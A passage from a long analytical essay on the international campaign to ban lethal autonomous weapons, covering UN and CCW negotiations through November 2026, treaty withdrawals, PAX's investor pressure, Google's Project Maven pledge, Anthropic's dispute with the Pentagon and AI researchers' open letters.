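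The other was to go through the UN General Assembly, as the supporters of the nuclear ban did. A majority votes to open negotiations, every UN member can attend, and the UN supplies the rooms and interpreters. Opponents may try to weaken the text, but they cannot stop it. Rosert and Sauer had also advised moving to a forum that decides by majority.

Either route would have ended the veto and brought in countries outside the CCW, which has 128 members to the UN's 193. The drawback was that the leading military powers would probably stay away.

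Supporters of a treaty began going to the UN General Assembly in 2023. Austria led a series of resolutions there, each starting in the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, where every UN member has a vote.

| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstained | What the resolution asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views |
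| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Informal consultations in New York in 2025 |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | That the CCW group complete its work, with a view to negotiations |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | That the CCW "advance to negotiations on an instrument" |

The full Assembly voted again each December from 2023 to 2025, with similar results. The majorities were far larger than the 122 states that adopted the nuclear ban, but none of the resolutions opened negotiations in New York. Governments with more than enough votes to start a treaty process used them in 2025 and 2026 to ask another forum, which doesn't take votes, to start one.

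The vote totals hardly changed in four years, which suggests that support was broad from the beginning but fairly shallow. Voting for a report or a round of consultations commits a government to little. The important change was that the United States supported the first two resolutions and opposed the next two. In October 2026 the other votes against came from Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

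In October 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Mirjana Spoljaric, who heads the ICRC, gave the campaign a deadline by jointly calling on governments to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. The UN and the Red Cross repeated the appeal with four months of 2026 left, warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" (The Irish Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026).

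### The review conference of November 2026

The expert group finished its work under a Dutch chair in early September 2026 and adopted a report by consensus. The Netherlands called this a significant breakthrough that could lead to global rules, according to The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026). Magnus Løvold, who covers the talks for a newsletter from the advocacy group Lex International, thought the United States and Russia had greatly weakened the report.

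The review conference in November had to decide what the group should do next. In late October Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, circulated a draft mandate. It would give negotiators 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028 to complete a draft protocol. A protocol is a binding agreement attached to the convention, like the one on blinding lasers. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama instead wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft within 2027.

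Stop Killer Robots also wanted a one-year deadline. It told governments that a mandate for anything less than a protocol would be "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject". In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch warned that failure to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed".

The conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda that day, but a clear majority soon backed negotiating a protocol by 2028. Halfway through the week, the campaign published its count under the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist, a legal news service, describes the 98 more cautiously as "supporting or open to negotiating" such an instrument. A government that is only open to negotiations may also be open to something weaker.

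Most of the bargaining took place behind closed doors. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text became weaker. By Thursday evening somebody had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday afternoon a "framework protocol" appeared on the screen, though few people seemed to know what that was. The pro-treaty majority then gave up the assumption that the result would be a protocol.

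Under the text as it stood at about two on Saturday morning, states were still to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. An hour and a half later, the text used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. The conference ended just before five.

Member states gave the expert group a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons systems. They did not decide whether the instrument would be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The group is to recommend one when it has a text.

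### Who blocked the treaty mandate, and how people took it

The United States and Russia both opposed a treaty mandate. The United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons and repeatedly raised procedural objections. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* report, diplomats told the newspaper that Russia was filibustering and not working in good faith, while American delegates were looking for wording that everyone could accept.

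Løvold blames both the United States and Russia, and writes that both got what they wanted. The publisher of his newsletter campaigns for a treaty, but his account is reasonable. The United States had voted against negotiations three weeks earlier and probably had little need to obstruct a text that Russia was already taking apart.

The positions of some American allies are harder to determine. The *Guardian*, in Bot Mutiny's summary, reported that European and NATO states, China and Iran expressed support for a new protocol or willingness to accept one. It also listed Britain, France, Germany, Turkey, Japan and South Korea among the countries that resisted a binding law and advocated a non-binding agreement. Perhaps some governments preferred not to have a protocol but would have accepted one if everyone else did.

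Countries outside the convention had even less influence. The conference excluded several of them from the negotiations, and on the last day the Egyptian delegation shouted at the chair over this. Any member, by contrast, could use the consensus rule to block a treaty that most of the world had voted for in October.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, and his foreign ministry defended the compromise. In a statement that Ziegler (2026) reproduces in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, the ministry called it "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament". The Swiss argued that more than ten years of discussion had finally led to drafting, and that the consensus rule made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also praised a "significant achievement", though she allowed that people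 might see the glass as half full or half empty.

Supporters of a treaty were much less pleased. ICRC (2026) said it "regrets" that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", and its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said the delay put "civilians and humanity at risk". Beatrice Fihn said diplomats were "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Fihn led the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) when it won the Nobel Peace Prize, and later founded Lex International. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, quotes both her and Stop Killer Robots.

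The Swiss are right that the new mandate goes further than the last one. Since 2023 the group's task had been to formulate "elements" of an instrument, and it must now produce the instrument. A complete draft would at least show which rules each government rejects. But the same countries can block it again in 2028, and the wording that would have directed the drafters towards a ban has been removed. A text that every government accepts may only restate existing law, as some of the wording circulated during the week would have done.

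### Why nobody has opened negotiations elsewhere

Calls to leave started again within hours. Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) urged dissatisfied states to "take the issue elsewhere, to an assembly where their voices will be heard". Løvold agreed. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the bans on cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, dismissed an American proposal to allow five years to sort out a mandate. She told the *Guardian* that governments can negotiate a treaty within 15 months, which is how long the cluster munition talks took after Norway's first meeting.

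It is unclear who would host the negotiations. In 1996 and 2006, a government volunteered while the disappointment was still fresh. A champion state has to set a date, pay for much of the diplomacy, circulate a draft and put up with angry allies.

Austria has come closest to repeating the landmine treaty for autonomous weapons. It led the General Assembly resolutions on them and hosted a conference in Vienna in April 2024. More than 140 countries attended, but Austria did not invite them to negotiate a treaty. In September 2026 six governments sponsored a forum in New York with the Red Cross, the Future of Life Institute and others. According to the institute, ministers and UN officials there called for treaty negotiations to begin at the CCW.

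Neither a lack of experience nor a lack of numbers explains this. Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand, four of the seven states that led the push in November, had belonged to the small group that ran the cluster munition process with Norway. So had Peru, whose ambassador drafted the mandate. Norway's first meeting on cluster munitions, in February 2007, drew 49 governments, and 46 of them endorsed its goal. The campaign counts 98 governments, twice as many as attended that meeting. Even if only half of them are serious, there are probably enough to begin.

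The usual argument for keeping negotiations in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is that a treaty needs the military powers. This argument is stronger in the case of autonomous weapons than it was for landmines. If the countries furthest ahead in military AI stay out, a treaty might mostly bind countries with little to give up, as the nuclear ban does. The CCW talks at least include the United States, Russia and China.

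Keeping the great powers in the talks for twelve years has achieved little. Russia has not changed its position, and the United States has gone from supporting the General Assembly's resolutions to opposing them. Russia can veto a CCW protocol even though the protocol would bind only the countries that chose to join it. Small countries can now buy drones with some autonomy or build them from commercial parts, so a treaty among 98 states would cover many possible buyers and suppliers, even without the great powers.

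A less obvious reason is that the CCW has never quite failed. Each time impatience grew, it produced something: an expert group in 2016, guiding principles in 2019, a stronger mandate in 2023 and now a promise of a draft. In 1996 the landmine campaigners had no reason to wait, because they had no prospect of a ban in that forum. A cautious government can now argue for waiting until 2028.

The pro-treaty governments had a veto in November too. The campaign had asked them to reject any mandate without a protocol, and a single objection would have stopped the weak one, but nobody objected. Blocking it might have left them with no talks at all, and with no alternative ready, that must have looked worse than a poor mandate. The lack of an alternative also made any threat to leave less credible. Belgium had warned in October that failure would "significantly weaken" confidence in the convention,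 but it accepted the result along with everyone else.

The pandemic explains little of the talks' slow progress. It delayed them by about a year and made it harder for diplomats to bargain informally, but the talks had run for six years in Geneva before it began, and another five years have passed since the 2021 conference.

The wars matter much more, though they both help and hinder the campaign. When it began, the weapons it opposed were hypothetical. Brazil's delegate told the November conference that they "are already in use", and added, "We are late in developing these norms". Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's chair, said that "slaughterbots" were killing innocent civilians. The Associated Press more cautiously reported activists' accounts that drones able to strike on their own had appeared in some conflicts, but added that nobody had yet deployed them widely.

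The AI systems that Israel and the United States have used for strikes in Gaza and Iran are better documented, but they mainly help people choose targets. Their use is stronger evidence about the effects of software that speeds up killing than about weapons that attack without a person's approval.

The use of autonomous weapons in war could give the campaign victims to point to, which it has lacked, but it also makes the weapons more valuable to the people who must agree to give them up. States banned blinding lasers before any army depended on them. Armies may soon depend on autonomous weapons, and each two-year mandate leaves less time to ban them first.

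The lack of a host government seems the most important of these explanations, because the other factors were present to some degree in earlier campaigns. The United States, Russia and China also stayed out of the landmine treaty, and Norway opened the cluster munition talks while American-led forces were still fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. But the recent wars also help explain why a host is so hard to find. A European government that wants American protection against Russia has good reason not to organise a treaty that the United States opposes.

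### Withdrawals from the older treaties

The treaties that campaigners want to repeat are losing members. Lithuania left the cluster munition convention in March 2025, the first country to do so. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland then gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty, and the last withdrawal, Poland's, took effect in February 2026. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending its membership of the landmine treaty. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and under its terms a country at war cannot complete a withdrawal.

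All five countries that withdrew share a border with Russia, which never joined either treaty and has used mines heavily in Ukraine. To them, giving up a weapon that an enemy will use anyway looks like a risk with no benefit. A general in any of these countries could make the same argument about autonomous drones, and it would be stronger because drones are likely to be more useful than mines.

The five withdrawals do not undo the landmine treaty, but they weaken stigma as a campaign method. They show that even democracies that rejected mines for years will accept the stigma of returning to them when they feel threatened. The campaign also loses potential allies, since a government that has just gone back to mines is unlikely to host talks on killer robots.

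A more hopeful reading is that the landmine treaty lasted more than a quarter of a century before any country left, and in that time countries destroyed millions of mines, which can no longer injure anyone. Harvard's clinic published its campaigners' guide in May 2026, three months after Poland's withdrawal took effect. The guide's title, *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament*, suggests that the clinic has not given up on the approach.

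It is also unclear how far geography explains the withdrawals. Norway borders Russia too, but when neighbouring Finland decided to leave the landmine treaty, the Norwegian government said it would stay.

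## Pressure on companies, investors and engineers

Campaigners can put pressure on banks without waiting for governments to negotiate a treaty. In 2009, a year after governments adopted the treaty banning cluster munitions, the Dutch organisation PAX (then called IKV Pax Christi) began publishing the names of institutions that financed the makers of these weapons. PAX later helped to found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and it used the same tactic when it turned to AI.

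### Listing the investors in cluster munitions

PAX produced the first list with FairFin, a Belgian group, and updated it almost every year. In the ninth edition, *Worldwide Investments in cluster munitions*, Beenes and Uiterwaal (2018) explain how they decided whom to name. They used the treaty's definition of a cluster munition and counted a company as a producer if any of its turnover came from these weapons or their key components. They set no minimum because a company can move money between its divisions, so a loan for a civilian factory may free up cash for cluster munitions.

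The researchers listed a producer only if they had evidence such as a contract, a delivery, a line in a government budget or a recent sales brochure. A company could get off the list by announcing that it would stop production within 12 months. The researchers contacted every producer they named, searched financial databases and annual reports for its shareholders and lenders, and asked financial institutions about their policies. They put investors in the producers in a "Hall of Shame", institutions with a complete policy against such investments in a "Hall of Fame", and those whose policies had gaps among the "Runners-Up". PAX wanted investors to end their investments and tell the producers why.

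PAX's 2018 report named 88 institutions that had invested $8.7 billion in seven producers of cluster munitions in Brazil, China, India and South Korea. The previous edition had named 166 institutions and $31 billion. Much of the drop came from removing two American companies, Textron and Orbital ATK, which had declared that they no longer made cluster munitions. PAX attributes their decision at least partly to pressure from the financial sector. That is plausible, but PAX was judging its own campaign, and a company may also drop a product for lack of orders.

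The Convention on Cluster Munitions helped campaigners put pressure on investors. It forbids member states to assist anyone in making the weapons, and PAX argues that financing a producer counts as assistance. By 2018, 11 states had passed laws against at least some of these investments, and another 35 had said they shared this interpretation. Only seven of the 88 investors that PAX found financing producers had their headquarters in member states. PAX credits the treaty for this, though all seven producers were in countries outside the treaty, and companies often raise money at home.

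The evidence was incomplete even for such a distinctive weapon. The Brazilian company Avibras had made rockets that carried 70 bomblets each, and PAX listed it without knowing whether it still made them. Avibras had taken the bomblet warheads off its website but still advertised the launcher. PAX left out most state-owned producers because the researchers could find no outside investors to put pressure on.

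PAX applied the method to nuclear weapons in *Don't Bank on the Bomb*, a series of reports that list the companies working on nuclear arsenals and the institutions that finance them. Some of those companies, such as Boeing, earn most of their money from other work. An investor who sells Boeing shares over nuclear missiles also gives up a stake in its airliner business. This makes divestment a bigger sacrifice, and the problem is much worse with AI companies.

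### The 2019 survey of technology companies

In 2019 PAX surveyed 50 technology companies in 12 countries for its report *Don't be evil?*, named after a former Google motto. These companies mostly made software, chips and sensors that somebody else might build into a weapon, so PAX could not simply list the makers of killer robots. It worried that some companies might contribute to such weapons without meaning to.

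PAX asked the companies about their activities and policies, and added its own research. According to Digital Watch's *New report looks at the role of tech companies*, it ranked them on three criteria: whether they developed technology that could be relevant to autonomous weapons, whether they worked on relevant military projects, and whether they had committed not to contribute to such weapons. Seven of the 50, including Google, earned the top rating, "best practices". South China Morning Post's *US tech giants ‘putting world at risk of killer AI’, study finds* reported that Amazon, Microsoft and Intel were among those rated "high concern".

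In its announcement, *Major Tech Companies may be putting world at risk from Killer Robots*, PAX summarised the answers by saying that Google and IBM weren't building lethal autonomous weapons and that Amazon and Microsoft "won't say". PAX counted silence against a company, which gave companies a reason to reply but also made the ranking partly a measure of public relations. A company that made object-recognition cameras, sold some to an army and had never mentioned autonomous weapons would do badly on all three criteria, even if the army only used the cameras to guard a fuel depot.

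PAX mainly wanted companies to adopt policies. The survey was part of a four-report project that, according to PAX's *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and the tech sector*, aimed to raise awareness in the private sector and help companies develop such policies. This was a milder request than the one made to investors in cluster munitions, and PAX had less leverage. No treaty banned autonomous weapons, so PAX could not tell a bank that financing them was illegal. There was also no agreed definition of these weapons to hold companies to.

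### Project Maven and Google's pledge

Google's staff did more than any disarmament group to put the company among the seven. Google had been helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, a programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. In April 2018 thousands of employees signed an open letter calling on the company to withdraw and to adopt a public policy of never building technology for war. Google decided not to renew the contract. The Arms Control Association's *Few Tech Firms Limit Autonomous Weapons* attributes that decision to the staff action. In June Google published AI principles that included a pledge not to design or deploy AI for weapons.

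The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots also wrote to Google's leaders that year, and academics from ICRAC, one of its members, organised a letter supporting the employees. These letters may have helped, but the employees had leverage that the campaign lacked. Google needed engineers to do the work, and skilled ones could easily find jobs elsewhere. Google's concessions also match the employees' demands fairly closely. It ended the contract and adopted a policy, though the policy still allowed other military work. It did not publicly support a treaty, the campaign's main goal.

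The employees objected to more than the campaign did at the time. Maven flagged objects for human analysts and did not attack anything, so it fell outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. Many of the engineers objected to helping with drone warfare at all. A few then joined the campaign. Laura Nolan, a Google engineer who resigned over Maven, became a speaker for the campaign and briefed diplomats, and she could explain from experience how such software fails.

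Google removed the pledge from its principles in February 2025, less than seven years after making it, arguing that democracies should lead in a global competition over AI. Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails*, note that the pledge had covered surveillance as well as weapons. Employees had won the concession in 2018 and PAX had given Google a good rating for it, but neither could make it last. Google could reverse its pledge by editing a web page, whereas a manufacturer that has closed a cluster bomb factory has to spend money to reopen it.

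### Anthropic's two conditions

Anthropic, a company much more deeply involved in military AI, refused the Pentagon in early 2026. The American developer of the Claude models was one of four AI companies that the Pentagon had hired in 2025, in a contract that the German broadcaster DW values at $200 million. According to Dorsey and colleagues, Claude was by then the only AI model in use on some classified systems. Armed forces used it to analyse intelligence and plan operations, among other things.

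The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted its AI suppliers to permit "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of people inside the United States or fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), published on 26 February, the company's chief executive wrote that its contracts had never included either use. The government had threatened to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it normally kept for foreign adversaries, and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the safeguards. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

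The deadline passed the next day. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the company be designated a supply chain risk. Both gave their orders in social media posts that cited no legal authority, Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) told military contractors in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*. OpenAI signed a contract within hours, according to Goutbeek (2026), *The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for opposing killer robots. Europe must respond*. Anthropic received formal confirmation of the designation on 4 March. The company told customers in Amodei (2026), *Where things stand with the Department of War*, that the designation covered only their use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

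### Two laws and two opposite rulings

The government had designated Anthropic under two separate laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court (Anthropic, 2026, appeal brief). The results so far conflict.

| | Case in California | Case in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
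| Early decision | March 2026: a judge blocks the designation while the case continues | April 2026: the appeals court declines to suspend the designation |
| Main decision | August 2026: the designation was unlawful | September 2026: the designation stands, by two votes to one |

The California judge found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation", Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, held instead in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

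The Washington judges also had to decide whether a supplier's openly stated limits could amount to a supply chain risk. The 2018 law defines such a risk as the risk that someone may sabotage a product or otherwise manipulate it to disrupt its use. Anthropic builds some of its restrictions into Claude, and the court noted that these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation already under way. The majority concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would change Claude to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered necessary and permitted.

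The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it for defence work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). In October Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, warning that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment whenever they refuse a Pentagon demand (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

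### Disarmament groups and the dispute

Human Rights Watch treated the dispute mainly as an argument for a treaty. Its *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) urged diplomats meeting in Geneva that week to strengthen the draft rules on autonomous weapons. It reported that a Pentagon memo from January had apparently dropped the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, the weaker American alternative to "meaningful human control".

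Other groups thought Anthropic's conditions were too narrow. In March several human rights organisations filed a brief that supported neither side. According to Tech Justice Law's *Statement* (2026), they argued that the limit on fully autonomous weapons did not address the danger to civilians from semi-autonomous AI that the Pentagon was already using. Dorsey and colleagues make a similar point and add that a ban on mass surveillance of Americans presumably permits mass surveillance of everyone else.

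The Future of Life Institute, which had funded the work on meaningful human control a decade earlier, responded most warmly. In its *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum* (2026), its chair praised Anthropic and OpenAI for defending the principle that AI should never kill people "without meaningful human control", and called fully autonomous weapons an affront to dignity. He published the statement on 27 February, the day Hegseth ordered the designation and turned to OpenAI.

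In Anthropic's own statement, Amodei did not mention meaningful human control, dignity or the talks in Geneva. He defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "automate selecting and engaging targets", but that wording has been common since the Pentagon's 2012 policy, so it is no sign that he borrowed from campaigners. Dorsey and colleagues think the company's position fits the UN talks well, but observe that its reasoning "does not publicly point to these initiatives". They describe the assurances Anthropic reportedly sought in language close to that of the diplomats, though this may be their own paraphrase.

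On this evidence, Anthropic shared the campaigners' concern about autonomous weapons without drawing on their concepts. Its argument resembles the one in *Losing Humanity*, though. Amodei wrote that current AI is "simply not reliable enough" for such weapons and cannot match the judgement of trained soldiers. But Human Rights Watch thought in 2012 that machines would never be good enough, and wanted a permanent ban. Amodei thinks they might become good enough, and offered to help the Pentagon improve them. He also wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical" to national defence.

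Amodei objected to mass surveillance on different grounds, calling it incompatible with democratic values however well the technology works. Campaigners who believe that no machine should decide to kill a person would want him to argue the same way about weapons. As things stand, Anthropic could drop its limit on autonomous weapons once it was satisfied with the systems and their safeguards, without contradicting anything he wrote.

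### Why the tactic is harder with AI

The strict rule behind PAX's investor lists would be unworkable for AI. It counts a company as a producer if it earns any income from a banned weapon, and it allows investors no exceptions for index funds or civilian projects. A fund that applied the rule to every company whose AI an army might use in an autonomous weapon would have to sell its shares in Google, Microsoft and Amazon. These are among the largest holdings in many pension portfolios, and few funds would consider selling them. A fund could instead object only to particular contracts, but many of these are secret.

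A bomblet has one purpose, which its maker knows, but an AI company can supply the same model to a hospital to summarise patients' records and to an army to summarise intelligence about possible targets. The army could later connect the model to a drone without changing the model itself. The developer can forbid this in a contract or train the model to refuse, but either way it has to keep restricting a customer that already has its product, which a company that stops making cluster munitions does not have to do.

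In the Anthropic case, part of the government's complaint concerned how Claude is trained. The court described how Anthropic trains it to follow a written constitution, a set of principles such as balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm. Developers use this kind of training partly for alignment, but here the designers and a very powerful user intended different things. Anthropic thinks a model that declines a forbidden task is working properly, while a commander may see it as a faulty or sabotaged weapon.

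Governments were also on the campaigners' side more often in the earlier cases. Dutch law forbids investment in makers of cluster munitions, so a Dutch pension fund that sold shares in Norinco, the Chinese company that once advertised a blinding laser, was doing what its government wanted. Anthropic, however, defied its own government, which was also a major customer. The Pentagon could punish it and find another supplier on the same day. One company's refusal may therefore change who does the work without stopping it, and the more responsible companies could lose out.

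Refusal still has some effect, since the Pentagon would hardly have fought so hard over two conditions if it could have replaced Claude easily. Anthropic also attracted supporters who rarely appear together in a disarmament campaign. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting the company in the Washington case, as did retired officers, Catholic theologians and a group called Values-Led Investors. These investors were defending a company that had refused to help with a weapon, whereas PAX had used investors to shame companies into giving one up. No disarmament organisation appears on the court's list of the supporting briefs.

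The employees' brief suggests that technology workers remain the campaigners' most useful allies inside the industry, as they were in 2018. But they may have less leverage now. Google's staff forced the company to give up one contract when few of its rivals had made military work a priority. By 2026 Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI all had agreements with the Pentagon, so an engineer who resigns in protest has fewer other employers to turn to.

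The Washington ruling could also discourage the public commitments that PAX's survey rewarded. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, calls the ruling troubling and says it widens what counts as a supply chain risk. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* says contractors may become more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. A company that objects to autonomous weapons may now prefer to say so in private, where its staff and investors cannot hold it to its word.

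Tegmark responded that basic rights should not depend on a company's internal policy, and that legislators should write the limits into law. Company policies are easy to change. In the same week that Anthropic held out against the Pentagon, it loosened its policy on catastrophic risks from AI, which had once included a pledge to stop training new models unless it could guarantee their safety in advance. A law against autonomous weapons would be harder to secure than a pledge, especially in the United States, but it would also bind any company that took over the contract after another refused it.

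## AI researchers and the Future of Life Institute join the weapons campaign

Max Tegmark had been calling for a ban on autonomous weapons since 2015. His Future of Life Institute was then about a year old, and its founders worried mainly about AI that people might one day be unable to control. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who shared that worry, spoke to the diplomats in Geneva in April 2015. According to GBH (2015), he also had the idea of an open letter from AI researchers. The institute released the letter on 28 July at a large AI conference in Buenos Aires.

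### The open letters

In the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), the researchers wrote that armies could have autonomous weapons within "years, not decades". They mentioned that robots might spare soldiers' lives and might also make wars easier to start, without trying to settle the matter. The "key question for humanity today", they wrote, was whether to start an arms race in military AI. They argued that if one major power pressed ahead, others would follow, and that the weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" because, unlike nuclear bombs, they needed no rare materials. Terrorists, dictators and warlords would eventually get hold of them.

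The researchers also did not want weapons makers to "tarnish their field" and turn the public against AI. They compared themselves to the chemists and biologists who had supported bans on chemical and biological weapons.

The Future of Life Institute (2015) counted 2,981 AI and robotics researchers and 17,190 other people among the early signatories of its open letter on autonomous weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015) lists Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, with 21 of his staff, and more than 14 current and past presidents of AI and robotics associations. The press was more interested in Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Steve Wozniak.

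The campaign welcomed the researchers' letter, which asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". This was one of the campaign's own ideas, in Article 36's words. The institute funded Heather Roff's study of the concept that same summer.

Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, helped to organise a second letter in August 2017, as he had the first, and 116 founders of robotics and AI companies in 26 countries signed it, according to IEEE Spectrum. It was released on the day the UN's expert group had been due to meet for the first time. In the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, the founders regretted the delay and warned of wars fought on a larger scale than ever before and at speeds people could not follow.

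They asked governments to find a way to protect everyone from these dangers, but did not ask for a ban. Fortune (2017) noted that the accompanying press release did. Perhaps the softer wording made it easier for company founders to sign. In its response, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2017) urged governments to start negotiations by the end of 2018 on a protocol banning the weapons.

### Scientists at the nuclear ban talks

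The institute had also campaigned for a ban on nuclear weapons. In March 2017 it delivered a letter supporting a ban to the Costa Rican diplomat who chaired the UN negotiations in New York. More than 3,000 scientists had signed it, including 28 Nobel laureates (Conn, 2017, *Hawking, Higgs and Over 3,000 Other Scientists Support UN Nuclear Ban Negotiations*). When the second round of talks began in June, the institute showed the delegates a five-minute film of laureates and a former US defense secretary backing the ban (Kumar, 2017, *FLI June, 2017 Newsletter*).

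The scientists mainly feared nuclear winter, while the nuclear campaigners talked about burned and irradiated people. The Future of Life Institute's *UN Ban on Nuclear Weapons Open Letter* (2018) describes the "most horrible hazard" as a nuclear winter in which smoke darkens the sky, harvests fail and most people on Earth may die. People who worry about human extinction usually start from this kind of danger.

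But the institute adopted the campaigners' strategy of stigma without much change. In its announcement, Conn quoted Beatrice Fihn, then head of ICAN, who said that stigma had left the market for landmines "pretty much extinct". Tegmark compared the nuclear powers to South Africa's apartheid government, which gave up power only because the majority forced it to.

### *Slaughterbots* and the 2018 pledge

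The two movements worked together most closely on *Slaughterbots*, a short film the institute produced. Russell screened it at an event the campaign hosted at the UN in Geneva on 13 November 2017, the first day of the expert group's meeting. In the film, a chief executive demonstrates a drone about the size of a biscuit that recognises a face, flies up to it and fires an explosive charge into the forehead. Terrorists soon obtain swarms of these drones and commit mass killings. Russell appears at the end to warn that the technology already exists and time is running out (Cussins, 2017, *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN*).

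Wareham (2018), the campaign's coordinator, wrote in *Report on Activities* that the film was "central in generating a slew of media coverage" during the two weeks of meetings. It had more than two million views before the end of the year. The institute made a sequel, *if human: kill()*, ahead of the 2021 talks, and Russell joined a panel discussion about it, according to *Future of Life Institute* (2021), a notice from his research centre, CHAI.

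In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute asked researchers and companies to sign its *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018), a promise not to take part in making, selling or using lethal autonomous weapons, or to support anyone who did. According to Conn's *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018), more than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed by the launch. They included Google DeepMind, Musk and Yoshua Bengio. Scientific American's *Don’t Let Robots Pull the Trigger* later reported 244 organisations and 3,187 individuals.

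The pledge covered only weapons that kill people without a human decision, so a signatory could still work on ship defences or remotely piloted drones. It also had no means of enforcement. DeepMind's parent company, Google, dropped a similar promise from its own principles in 2025.

### What each side gained

Support from AI researchers gave the campaigners technical authority. When opponents repeated that killer robots were science fiction, campaigners could now reply that thousands of people who built AI for a living disagreed. At the November 2017 talks, Sean Legassick of DeepMind told diplomats that his company supported a ban, and two other experts thought inspectors could verify a ban in much the same way as the one on chemical weapons.

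The scientists' influence on governments is harder to judge. By the campaign's count, seven states had called for a ban before the 2015 letter and 22 had done so by the end of the November 2017 meeting. Most announced their position at UN meetings, where campaigners were also lobbying them, so the increase can't be attributed to the scientists alone. The governments that mattered most were not persuaded. According to Wareham, Israel still spoke of the weapons' "futuristic nature", and the United States and Britain said it was "too early" to support a prohibition.

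The film also had a drawback. At its launch in 2013, the campaign had tried to stop people thinking of the *Terminator* films, but now it was best known for another piece of science fiction. The villains in *Slaughterbots*, though, are the people who use the robots, which have no will of their own.

Through the weapons campaigners, people working on AI safety gained access to diplomats. They had many ideas about future AI but little experience of the UN, while the campaigners already knew its officials and procedures. Few ambassadors in 2017 would have welcomed people who wanted to discuss superintelligence, but Futurism's *3,000 of the World’s Smartest Minds Have Come Together* reported that the Irish ambassador to the UN called scientists "vital partners" at an event for the nuclear letter.

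Autonomous weapons also gave the institute a specific policy to ask for that AI researchers largely agreed on. In its poll on the Asilomar Principles, a set of guidelines for AI, the principle against an arms race in autonomous weapons received the most support.

### A different argument against the same weapons

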